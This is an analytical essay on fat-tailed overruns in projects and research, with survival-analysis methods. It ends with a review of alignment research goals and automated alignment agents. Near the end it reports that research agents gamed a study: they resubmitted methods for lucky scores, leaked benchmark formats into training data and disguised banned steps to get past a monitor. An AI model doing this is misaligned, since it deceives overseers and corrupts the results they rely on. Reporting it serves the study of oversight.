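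The exponents are added together, so two approaches with an α of 1.3 each, as in the main IT fit, have a combined α of 2.6, almost the same as that of the modular projects. Even three approaches with an α of 0.97 each, which have infinite means on their own, have a combined α of 2.91.

This insurance costs money, because the sponsor pays every team until one succeeds. With two approaches that each have an α of 1.3, the chance of spending more than three times the budget for one approach is 35 percent, compared with 24 percent for a single approach, but the chance of spending more than ten times that budget falls from 5 percent to 1.5 percent. At four times the budget, the chance of spending more is the same for both options, whatever the value of α. A second approach is therefore a good way to avoid a catastrophic overrun, but it is unlikely to save money on an ordinary project.

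All of this assumes that the approaches fail for unrelated reasons. If they do, three approaches that each have an α of 1.3 have a combined α of 3.9. But if there is a 5 percent chance that they share a flaw, such as a wrong assumption or a common supplier, and all three then take equally long, the chance of taking more than ten times as long as planned becomes about 20 times higher, and the chance of taking more than 100 times as long becomes about 8,000 times higher. The far tail again has an α of 1.3, the same as for a single approach. Adding a fourth or fifth approach with the same flaw would hardly help, so a planner would do better to look for one without it.

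Shared causes of delay also hurt projects with required steps. *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2026) gives the example of the Boeing 787, which relied on about fifty main suppliers. A shortage of fasteners slowed many assembly tasks at once, and such delays eventually added up to years.

Wu and colleagues argue that planners who treat delays as independent can badly underestimate the worst case. Suppose two consecutive tasks share three months of slack, and two different suppliers could each delay one of them by two months. Neither delay affects the finish date by itself, but together they push it back by a month. A planner who checks one supplier at a time will see no risk. Wu and colleagues also proved that finding the worst combination of delays is NP-hard, even if no supplier affects more than two tasks. This means that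 no known method can find it efficiently for every large project.

### Several mechanisms can produce the same power law

Cascades can produce power laws, but a power law alone does not show that cascades occurred. Santolini, Ellinas and Nicolaides (2020) tested this in *Uncovering the fragility of large-scale engineering project networks*, using planned and actual activity durations from 14 engineering projects. They counted groups of linked activities that had all missed their planned duration, and the sizes of these groups roughly followed a power law. When they shuffled the deviations at random among the activities, which removed any real spreading, the group sizes still followed a power law.

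The exponents were 0.6 to 1.4 in the real data and 1 to 3 after shuffling, so the real groups were larger, which is evidence of spreading. Deviations were also correlated up to four activities downstream. These results don't prove that one delay caused the next. The study measured how long each activity took, and a late start doesn't by itself make an activity take longer. Neighboring activities may instead have shared a contractor or a spell of bad weather.

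Bad estimates can create a fat tail even without interdependence. An overrun is the ratio of true cost to estimated cost, so it becomes very large when the estimate is close to zero. If an estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the true cost, the chance that the overrun exceeds x is exactly 1/x, which is a power law with an α of 1. The $1,500 IT job that cost $425,000 could be an example. But if careless estimates for small jobs explained the whole IT tail, small projects should have fatter tails than large ones, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference.

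A power law can also come from the way troubled projects end. If projects' costs compound at 20 percent a year, and projects finish or get cancelled at a constant rate of 26 percent a year, their final costs follow a power law. Its α is the ending rate divided by the growth rate, or 1.3. In this model, sponsors could thin the tail just by cancelling projects sooner.

These explanations call for different remedies, but researchers can't distinguish them using project totals alone. They would need cost records for each component. If the cause is one fat-tailed component, most of an extreme overrun should come from that component. In a cascade, the overrun should spread over time from one component to those linked to it, whereas a shared cause should raise the costs of many components at about the same time, whether or not they are linked.

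## The record of first-of-a-kind development and research

Construction is a distant comparison for research because the builders of a reactor or a wind farm know before they start that such a thing can work, while a research team often doesn't know whether its idea will. Projects that mainly produced new technology or knowledge are a closer match, although their records are sparser and mostly older.

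### Forty-four pioneer plants

In the 1970s, cost estimates for plants that turn coal or shale into liquid fuel kept rising, and the US Department of Energy paid the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to find out why. Companies had built too few of these plants to analyze, so *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) studied 44 broadly similar chemical, oil and mineral plants in the United States and Canada.

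Thirty-four companies supplied more than 400 items of data per plant under nondisclosure agreements. The average plant cost $175 million in 1980 prices. Most plants used some technology new to commercial use, but the sample included a few standard plants for comparison. RAND asked companies not to choose a plant just because it had gone badly.

The cost analysis covers 106 estimates for 40 of the plants. The team adjusted them for inflation and for changes in a plant's planned capacity or products, and removed the cost of strikes, bad weather and new regulations. Such outside events, which companies often blame for their overruns, explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall.

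RAND divided each estimate by the actual cost, which is the inverse of the overrun ratio. The table turns its averages back into overruns.

| When the company made the estimate | Estimates | Average overrun | Range within one standard deviation | Error that companies usually expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During R&D | 7 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 3.7 | ±40% |
| Before fully defining the project | 18 | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 | ±30% |
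| After defining the project | 30 | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.6 | ±20% |
| During engineering | 27 | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.4 | ±10% |
| Near the end of engineering | 24 | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | ±5% |

The true averages were somewhat higher, because inverting an average ratio gives a lower number than averaging the inverted ratios.

A company that approved a full design had normally committed itself to building the plant, so the third row is the closest match to the final investment decision that Flyvbjerg's group uses as a baseline. A final cost of 1.3 times the estimate at that point is unremarkable, and the average for railways is higher. But a company that relied on an estimate from the R&D stage should have expected to pay about twice the estimate, and research planners often have nothing better than an estimate of that kind.

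### The regression equation

Merrow and his co-authors then looked for features that would have predicted the overruns in advance. Their best equation is

E/A = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137C + 0.00111D − 0.04011P

where E is the estimate and A the actual cost. The other letters stand for:

- **N, new technology.** The percentage of the estimated cost that goes to technology nobody has used commercially.
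- **I, impurities.** A rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble engineers had during development with impurities building up in the process.
- **C, complexity.** The number of process steps linked together in the plant.
- **D, detail.** The percentage of three easily forgotten items, such as the cost of staff before opening, that the estimate includes.
- **P, project definition.** A score from 2 to 8, where 2 means that the company has finished the engineering and studied the actual site, and 8 means that it has done neither.

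The coefficient on P, which measures how vague the plan is, changes from −0.04011 to −0.06361 if the process is still in R&D. A vague plan therefore does about 60 percent more harm when the technology is unproven.

Suppose a company is considering two plants with six steps each, and both estimates include one of the three items. The first plant uses only proven technology and has a fairly well-defined plan. The second spends 60 percent of its budget on new technology that is still in R&D. It has had serious trouble with impurities, and its plan is vague.

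| | Proven plant | Effect on E/A | Unproven plant | Effect on E/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 1.122 | | 1.122 |
| New technology | 0% | 0 | 60% | −0.178 |
| Impurities | 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.085 |
| Complexity | 6 | −0.068 | 6 | −0.068 |
| Detail | 33% | +0.037 | 33% | +0.037 |
| Project definition | 4 | −0.160 | 6, in R&D | −0.382 |
| **Predicted E/A** | | **0.93** | | **0.45** |
| **Predicted overrun** | | **1.08** | | **2.24** |

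If both estimates are $100 million, the company should expect to pay about $108 million for the proven plant and $224 million for the unproven one. Almost half of the gap between the two predicted ratios comes from project definition.

The company can reduce the second plant's overrun by waiting until it has completed the R&D and improved the definition score from 6 to 4. The predicted ratio of final cost to estimated cost then falls from 2.24 to 1.50. However, the plant doesn't necessarily get cheaper. If it still costs $224 million, only the estimate has changed, rising from $100 million to about $150 million.

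Complexity has a smaller effect than the models of cascading faults might suggest. Doubling the number of steps from 6 to 12 lowers the ratio by 0.068, about as much as spending another 23 percent of the budget on new technology. But the number of steps is a crude measure of interdependence, since it doesn't show how far a fault in one step would spread. Adding plant size and project length did not improve the equation.

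### How far to trust the fit

The equation explains 83 percent of the variation in E/A, which is unusually high for project data. Its predictions are within 5 percentage points of the true ratio for 47 percent of the estimates, within 10 points for 83 percent, and within 17 points for all of them.

The equation is probably less accurate than it appears. The 106 estimates come from only 40 plants, so many of them describe the same project at different stages. The team chose its variables from a very long list after seeing which ones worked, and it did not test the equation on plants outside the sample. Engineers rated how much trouble they had with impurities during development, and they may have remembered more trouble at plants that went badly. RAND warned companies against taking the coefficients literally, although it later published a guide to applying them, the *Pioneer Plants Study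 User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983).

The equation is also a poor guide to the tail. RAND used E/A because a few extremely bad estimates would have dominated an analysis of overruns. An estimate at 20 percent of the actual cost means an overrun of 5, and one at 10 percent means an overrun of 10. These estimates are only 10 points apart in E/A, so an equation can fit E/A well and still predict the largest overruns poorly.

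The same effect makes the forecast lopsided. The equation's standard error is 0.083, so a rough 95 percent range for the unproven plant runs from 0.28 to 0.61 on RAND's scale, which means a final cost of 1.6 to 3.6 times the estimate. The proven plant's final cost ranges from 0.9 to 1.3 times the estimate. The standard error is the same for both plants, but novelty moves the unproven plant lower on RAND's scale, where an error of that size changes the overrun far more.

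RAND also left out some estimates that would have made the record look worse. In several cases, managers had rejected an estimate as too high and sent it back to be cut, usually by removing contingency money and substituting optimistic assumptions. The reduced estimates were routinely further from the actual cost than the originals, which had usually been too low already.

### Plants that opened but didn't work

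Some pioneer plants also produced less than planned after they opened. Of the 43 plants for which the team had production records, 22 failed to reach 85 percent of their design capacity, the usual minimum goal, in the second half of their first year. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 percent of capacity, while the others averaged 66 percent.

Here the number of new steps predicted trouble better than the share of the budget spent on them. Each new step reduced a plant's output by almost 10 percentage points. That makes sense if the failure of any one step, cheap or expensive, can stop the whole plant.

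Poor output multiplies the effect of a cost overrun. If the unproven plant costs 2.24 times its estimate and runs at 50 percent of capacity instead of 85, its owner has paid 3.8 times as much as planned for each unit of annual output, but a database of construction costs would show only the 2.24-fold increase.

Many of the problems surfaced late. Companies had planned to spend an average of three and a half months on start-up, the period when engineers first run the plant and fix its faults. They spent an average of seven, although the great majority finished within four. A few very long start-ups, the longest of which took 34 months, must have pulled up the average.

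R&D varied in length by far the most of any stage. It lasted 25 months on average but took as long as 170, while construction averaged 24 months and never took more than 53. These figures are durations rather than schedule overruns, and some of the spread reflects the mix of plants, since standard plants had no R&D stage.

Companies can use what they learn from a first plant to improve later ones. Hess (1985) found in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* that engineers typically needed four or five years to fix the basic performance problems of an innovative plant. A company that starts its second plant during those years may repeat the mistakes of the first.

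### Weapons development and production

In a weapons program, engineers design and test a new system during development, and factories make copies of it during production. Development resembles research more than production does. The aerospace and defense rows of the Oxford table don't separate the two, but RAND tried to in some of its early studies.

Perry, Smith and colleagues (1971), in *System Acquisition Strategies*, collected data on 24 American systems from the 1960s, including aircraft, missiles, sonars and a tank. Programs cost about 40 percent more than estimated at the start of development, after corrections for inflation and the number of units bought. The development phase alone seemed to overrun by 50 to 100 percent, but RAND had trouble establishing that figure because the military often charged late development work to production.

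Development overruns have a limited effect on a program's total cost because development costs less than production. In a study of major defense programs, McNicol puts production at typically about five times the cost of development. A program with a budget of $1 billion for development and $5 billion for production would cost $8.4 billion if it overran by 40 percent. If development made up $1.5 billion to $2 billion of that, it would have overrun by 50 to 100 percent, and production by only 28 to 38 percent. The 40 percent average therefore understates the risk in development, which is the part closest to research.

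An overrun of 1.5 to 2.0 is also fairly close to the average of 2.0 for pioneer plants whose costs were estimated at the R&D stage. Both studies found larger overruns where projects attempted a bigger technical advance. Weapons contractors spend public money, but most of the plant owners were spending their own, so the agreement suggests that novelty raises overruns even when the sponsor has good reason to want an honest estimate.

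Programs in the 1970s seemed to do much better, but the ones studied had not finished. Dews, Smith and colleagues (1979), in *Acquisition Policy Effectiveness*, found an average overrun of 1.20 and a median of 1.06 across 31 unfinished programs, and credited new management policies with much of the improvement. The 17 programs that were more than three years past approval for full-scale development averaged 1.34, so the 14 younger ones, which had had little time to overrun, averaged only about 1.03.

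Later results support that explanation. RAND's 2006 study of completed programs from the previous 30 years found average cost growth of 46 percent, according to DefenceTalk. Younossi, Arena and colleagues (2007) found in *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* that development cost growth had stayed high for three decades without significant improvement.

Dews and his colleagues also found that programs with rival hardware designs averaged 1.16, while programs without them averaged 1.53. This fits the argument that parallel approaches protect against extreme overruns, but both samples were small. Competition also became common only in the 1970s, so the gap may just reflect that the competitive programs were younger. *Surveying Cost Growth*, a review of the defense literature, lists a finding of no statistically significant difference between competitive and noncompetitive programs.

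The most recent official figures come from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress. Of 72 major defense programs, 46 reported cost increases in the past year, totaling $122 billion, 16 reported decreases totaling $47 billion, and 10 reported no change. These are one-year changes, so they can't be compared directly with RAND's overruns, but they show that estimates still mostly move upward.

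### A few space projects with most of the overruns

NASA's record looks more like IT's, with many projects near budget and a few very large overruns. GAO's *NASA* (2025) reports that most major projects that had completed development since 2009 avoided significant cost overruns, but that three of 53 accounted for almost half of the total overrun. On average, those three overran by about 16 times as many dollars as the other 50.

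The projects now in development show the same pattern. In GAO's *NASA* (2026), only three of 18 projects reported overruns in the past year, totaling $501 million. The portfolio's cumulative overruns have reached almost $4.7 billion, and the Orion crew capsule accounts for nearly three quarters of that, or about $3.5 billion, according to GAO's summary as reprinted by NASA Watch.

These figures are in dollars, so a very large project with a moderate percentage overrun can dominate them. They show that NASA's total overrun comes mostly from a handful of projects, but they don't give the tail exponent.

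### The Webb telescope and the Human Genome Project

The James Webb Space Telescope and the Human Genome Project both cost billions and depended on technology that was not ready when planning began. The telescope went far over budget, while the genome project finished early.

In its 2009 baseline, NASA put the Webb telescope's cost at about $5.0 billion and its launch in June 2014. It raised the cost estimate to $8.8 billion in 2011 and $9.7 billion in 2018, and the telescope launched on December 25, 2021. Webb therefore cost about 1.9 times its baseline, unadjusted for inflation, and launched seven and a half years late.

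The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a plan to determine the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA within 15 years for $3 billion. Its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, after the United States had spent about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices. That is a cost ratio of 0.9 and a schedule ratio of about 0.83.

Repetition is an obvious explanation for the difference. Laboratories read DNA in fragments of several hundred bases, so they repeated the same task many millions of times. If one reading failed, a technician could run it again at little cost. The laboratories also practiced on the smaller genomes of bacteria, yeast and a worm before they sequenced most of the human one. Webb had to work the first time because it would be too far from Earth for astronauts to repair.

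The two projects also differ in how much a single failure could affect the rest of the work. Webb's builders got some practice from making the 18 similar segments of its main mirror, but all the telescope's parts had to survive launch, unfold and work together. Engineers counted 344 places where a single failure could have ruined the mission. In the DNA work, a failed reading of one fragment didn't affect the others.

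Repetition also can't easily explain how the genome project stayed within its budget. In 1990, reading one finished base cost around $10, so 3 billion bases would have cost $30 billion, ten times the budget. By the end, the cost per base had fallen below 10 cents. Hess found that unit costs normally fall by 20 to 30 percent with experience, and in studies of this kind such rates are usually per doubling of output. At that rate, a hundredfold drop takes 13 to 21 doublings, so output has to grow at least several thousandfold and perhaps a millionfold. Practice alone might have been enough if costs fell by 30 percent per doubling, but better sequencing machines probably account for much of the drop.

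The genome project's planners had in effect bet on technology that didn't exist yet, and the bet paid off. Solar developers benefited similarly from falling panel prices. Sequencing the genome in separate fragments helped, because laboratories could adopt a new machine halfway through and keep the sequence they had already read. Changing Webb's mirror or sunshield halfway through construction would have meant redesigning much of the telescope. Competition may have helped too, since a private company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome faster.

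The project's schedule record, one of the best in big science, also depends on the definition of "complete." The 2003 sequence covered about 92 percent of the genome. The remaining 8 percent was the hardest part, largely repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read reliably, and scientists published a complete sequence only in 2022. Measured against a goal of reading every base, the effort took more than 31 years instead of 15, a schedule ratio of about 2.1. The project's leaders had good reason to stop in 2003, because nearly all the known genes were in the part they had read.

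### Research that never reached its goal

Webb and the genome project both ended with something their sponsors could call finished. Many research programs don't, so they have no final cost or duration to put in a database.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the US Space Force terminated OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, in April 2026, after more than 13 years of development and more than $7 billion in spending. Nobody knows what a working OCX would have cost. A researcher who enters $7 billion as its final cost would be recording a failed project as if it had been completed at that price.

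Official records can make a cancellation look like good cost control. When the Army terminated the M-10 Booker, an armored vehicle, after more than seven years of development, the program's estimated cost fell by 62 percent, which is one of the best results in the portfolio in a table of annual cost changes.

Sponsors can also change the goal. They usually do so in one of these ways:

- **Buying less.** In the 1970s weapons programs, cuts in the number of units almost exactly offset all the other cost increases, so total spending stayed close to plan. The Navy recently cut its Constellation frigate program from 20 ships to two.
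- **Accepting worse performance.** Owners of many of the worst pioneer plants permanently lowered their official capacity, after which the plants no longer fell as far short of it.
- **Starting again under a new name.** The Army has spent eight years and three acquisition efforts on an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. Nearly 10,000 units are going into storage, and the Army plans to start a new program to develop a replacement.

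A new program gets a new budget and start date. Anyone measuring how long it takes to give soldiers a working headset should count from 2018, but a database of programs will probably record only the new program's later start date.

### How to count the unfinished cases

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know how long those patients have survived so far but not how long they will survive in total. Statisticians call such a case *censored*, and survival analysis is a set of methods for using it without assuming a value for the unknown survival time.

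Suppose a funder has supported ten research projects, each planned to take two years:

- Six reached their goals, after 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 years.
- Two are still running, after 6 and 10 years.
- The funder cancelled two, after 3.5 and 6 years.

The six successes took four years on average, which gives a schedule ratio of 2.0 for those projects alone. One of the six took more than five years, which suggests a 17 percent chance of such a delay if only successes are counted. Three of the other four projects had also passed five years without reaching their goals.

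The Kaplan-Meier method, the standard tool for such data, moves through time and updates the odds whenever a project finishes. The chance that a project takes longer than t years is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each time up to t at which a project finished. Here d is the number that finished at that time, and n is the number still running just before it. Unfinished projects count in n for as long as anyone observed them, and then drop out.

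At two years, two of ten projects finish, so S is 0.8. At three years, one of the remaining eight finishes, and S falls to 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7. The funder cancels a project at 3.5 years, which leaves six running. One of the six finishes at four years and one of the remaining five at five years, so S(5) is 0.7 × 5/6 × 4/5, or about 0.47. By year eight, only two are still under observation, and when one of them finishes, S halves to 0.23.

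| How the forecaster treats unfinished projects | More than 3 years | More than 5 years | More than 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Counts them as censored | 70% | 47% | 23% |
| Counts the cancelled ones as never finishing | 70% | 50% | 38% |

The second row assumes that the two cancelled projects had the same prospects as those that continued, though cancelled projects usually have worse prospects. The third row assumes that neither would ever have reached its goal. The second row is better if the funder cancelled them for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a change of government. A forecaster can report both rows as a range.

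None of the rows gives an average duration, because the data end before every project has finished. The average in the second row is at least six years, a minimum calculated by assuming that every project still unfinished at year ten finishes that day. The median, which is five years in the second row, is safer to use.

The same correction works for the tail exponent α. With unfinished cases, the number on top of the usual formula includes only finished projects, while the sum of logarithms below it includes all of them:

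α = finished projects / sum of ln(x/m) over all projects

In the earlier example, three projects finished at 3, 4 and 8 times their budgets, and with a threshold of 2, α was about 1.2. Adding a project that the sponsor cancelled at 6 times its budget raises the sum from 2.49 to 3.58, so α falls to 3 divided by 3.58, or 0.84, and the mean becomes infinite. Wrongly counting the cancelled project as finished would give an α of 1.12. Four cases are far too few for a real estimate, but a single cancelled project can make the difference between a finite and an infinite mean.

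Redefined goals can be handled the same way. If a sponsor lowers the target after six years, the forecaster can count the original goal as censored at six years and treat the new goal as a separate case. This requires a record of the original goal, and exploratory research may not have one precise enough to use.

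## What alignment research's own record shows

A schedule overrun in research can be measured only if researchers state a goal, say when they expect to reach it, and keep the goal unchanged long enough to compare their estimate with the result. Few alignment programs have done all three. The clearest cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and so far none of them is a plain missed deadline.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

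In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use huge amounts of computing power to have it do most of the remaining work. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that July.

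The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining people that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Citing about six people familiar with the team, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that it never came close to getting its 20 percent, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

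OpenAI abandoned this program before its July 2027 deadline, so in survival analysis the case is censored at about 0.22 of its planned duration. If a database recorded the program as completed, it would look like an extremely well-managed four-year project that finished in ten months and spent a small part of its budget.

If the Superalignment team had still been working in 2029, a forecaster would not have known how much of the delay came from the difficulty of the research and how much from the missing chips. Sponsors of reactors and Olympic Games usually pay more when the work turns out harder than planned, whereas Superalignment apparently got less compute than planned from the start. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

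The test for completion was also unusual, and less clear-cut than whether a reactor is connected to the grid. According to a footnote in the announcement, solving the problem included giving evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community that it was solved. This is sensible, since a solution nobody trusts would be of little use, but it makes the completion date depend on when other researchers agree.

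### Interpretability and its changing goals

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, for example whether a model is planning something that doesn't appear in its written answer. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a target for the company to use this work to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, as quoted by Longterm Wiki.

It is hard to say what would count as hitting this target. "By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year, a one-year difference on a plan of roughly two years. The target gives no numbers for "reliably" or "most", and nobody has the complete list of model problems needed to calculate a share.

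Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on the long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking the networks into components and describing how they interact. Over the past year it has moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only their text may catch less. Another is that the team has had to investigate real incidents of misbehavior.

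The redefined goal was full understanding, an open-ended ambition without a deadline. Tools for catching misbehavior are arguably closer to what Amodei promised by a set date. Lindsey describes improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect a model's internal activity as increasingly urgent, which suggests that much of that work remains. Anthropic will probably miss the target if it is due at the start of 2027, but the outcome is uncertain if it is due at the end of that year.

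Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, presented the change and recommended tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

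A field can drop a goal that was within reach. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field gave up on studying networks directly because of a misreading. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata attributes these neurons to mostly fixable problems in the models and tools of the time. With ordinary improvements to the design of one early image model, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and understanding individual neurons is still some way from understanding a whole network. But if the argument is even partly right, two of the leading teams turned away from full understanding just as it was becoming easier, and a record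 of their decisions would make the original goal look harder than it was.

### A goal that Anthropic met early

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. When it completes or substantially changes a goal, it archives the original wording in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which gives forecasters a record they need and usually can't get.

On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined, hundreds of outsiders whom it pays to find such prompts. The target date was January 1, 2027. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" and warned that progress on a research problem can be hard to predict. It declared the goal complete on October 6, after 229 of the planned 316 days,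 a schedule ratio of 0.72.

This is the best-documented case, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal concerns misuse by outsiders, which is at the edge of alignment research. The company also said at the start that it already had a technical path in mind, so much of the uncertainty may have been resolved before the schedule began, as it is when a chemical plant's owner finishes the R&D before giving an estimate.

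### Why the cases give no distribution

| Goal | Set | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core problems of superintelligence alignment (OpenAI) | July 2023 | July 2027 | Abandoned in May 2024, when OpenAI closed the team |
| Detect most model problems reliably (Anthropic) | 2025 | 2027 | Still open |
| Fully understand neural networks (Anthropic) | No clear date | None | Redefined during 2026 |
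| Reverse-engineer neural networks (Google DeepMind) | No clear date | None | Redefined during 2025 |
| Match the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks (Anthropic) | February 2026 | January 2027 | Met in October 2026 |

The closest thing to a miss is OpenAI's promise of computing power, which concerned inputs rather than research results. The lack of a clear miss doesn't mean that alignment research runs on time, because ambitious goals can easily be dropped or rewritten before their deadlines, and modest goals are the most likely to last long enough to be met.

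These cases are not enough to estimate the tail exponent α, even if the tail begins at the planned duration. The jailbreak project finished at 0.72 of its planned duration, Superalignment ended at 0.22, and Amodei's target date hasn't passed. No case has reached the tail, so the formula for α gives zero divided by zero.

The tail share is almost as poorly known. One finished project that didn't overrun gives a standard 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to more than 95 percent for the share of projects that overrun.

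More cases would help only slowly. To distinguish the exponent of 1.3 for IT costs from the 0.97 for the Oxford database's mixed group, a researcher would need about 60 cases in the tail. Only about 11 percent of IT projects reached the tail, so at the same rate a researcher would need roughly 550 finished alignment projects with clear deadlines.

### Automated research on ten measurable failures

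Superalignment's central idea was an automated alignment researcher, and by 2026 other teams had built one to do part of the job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), falling for jailbreaks, and inventing facts.

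For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, got a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results but could not copy answers from a stronger model.

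The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.5 out of 1 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed 40 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The team combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 40, 40 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks gets about 25 percent overall, and one that doesn't improve the score on one of the benchmarks gets zero. The team also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

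The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Ten useless methods would do this by chance about once in a thousand tries. The gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger, and in most of the tests in which an auditing program held longer conversations with the model.

On sycophancy, two runs of the complete system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap, so most of the measured problem remained.

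The agents did impressively against people, but the comparison was lopsided. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At the study's rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher, running five agents for that long cost about $130, not counting the chips, while one human idea could cost $1,200.

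However, the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, so some of the winner's lead is luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

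In a second test, whose result is harder to explain away, the team started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so expert guidance at the start seems to add little for failures with good benchmarks.

In a test closer to real development, the team also had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures, so it left out much of what Anthropic's training was for.

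None of these results measure overruns. The agents had a fixed amount of time and no score to reach, so they could do badly but not run late. The experiment shows that one attempt can be quick and cheap, so a bad idea wastes little time or money. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not last, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each trial took three days instead of 30 minutes, 150 trials shared among five agents would take three months instead of two days.

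The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a banned step so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide it. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on a high score could tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

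### Judging which research is worth doing

An agent can use a benchmark to check whether its method worked, but it has no such score for choosing what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models make that choice. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to rate them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

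Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Both proposals answered the same question and came from the same model, so many pairs were probably close in quality. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent, counting only judgments in which a researcher had strong confidence.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, give or take about 10 points. The other models were close to chance.

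General ability doesn't seem to help much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the gap may come from a specific bias. Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60 percent come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, far fewer than guessing would. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. This looks more like a bias developers could fix than a general lack of judgment.

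It is also unclear how good the human answers are. Before the discussion, researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* doubted that this kind of setup gave the judges enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark shows researchers' preferences rather than whether the proposals would have worked.

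The 53 percent may matter more to a forecaster than any of the model scores. If experienced people often disagree about which project is better, a funder will sometimes fund the wrong one for a year without any warning. Such disagreement also suggests that OpenAI's test for success, convincing the research community, could take a long time to pass, although researchers may agree more readily about finished results than about plans.

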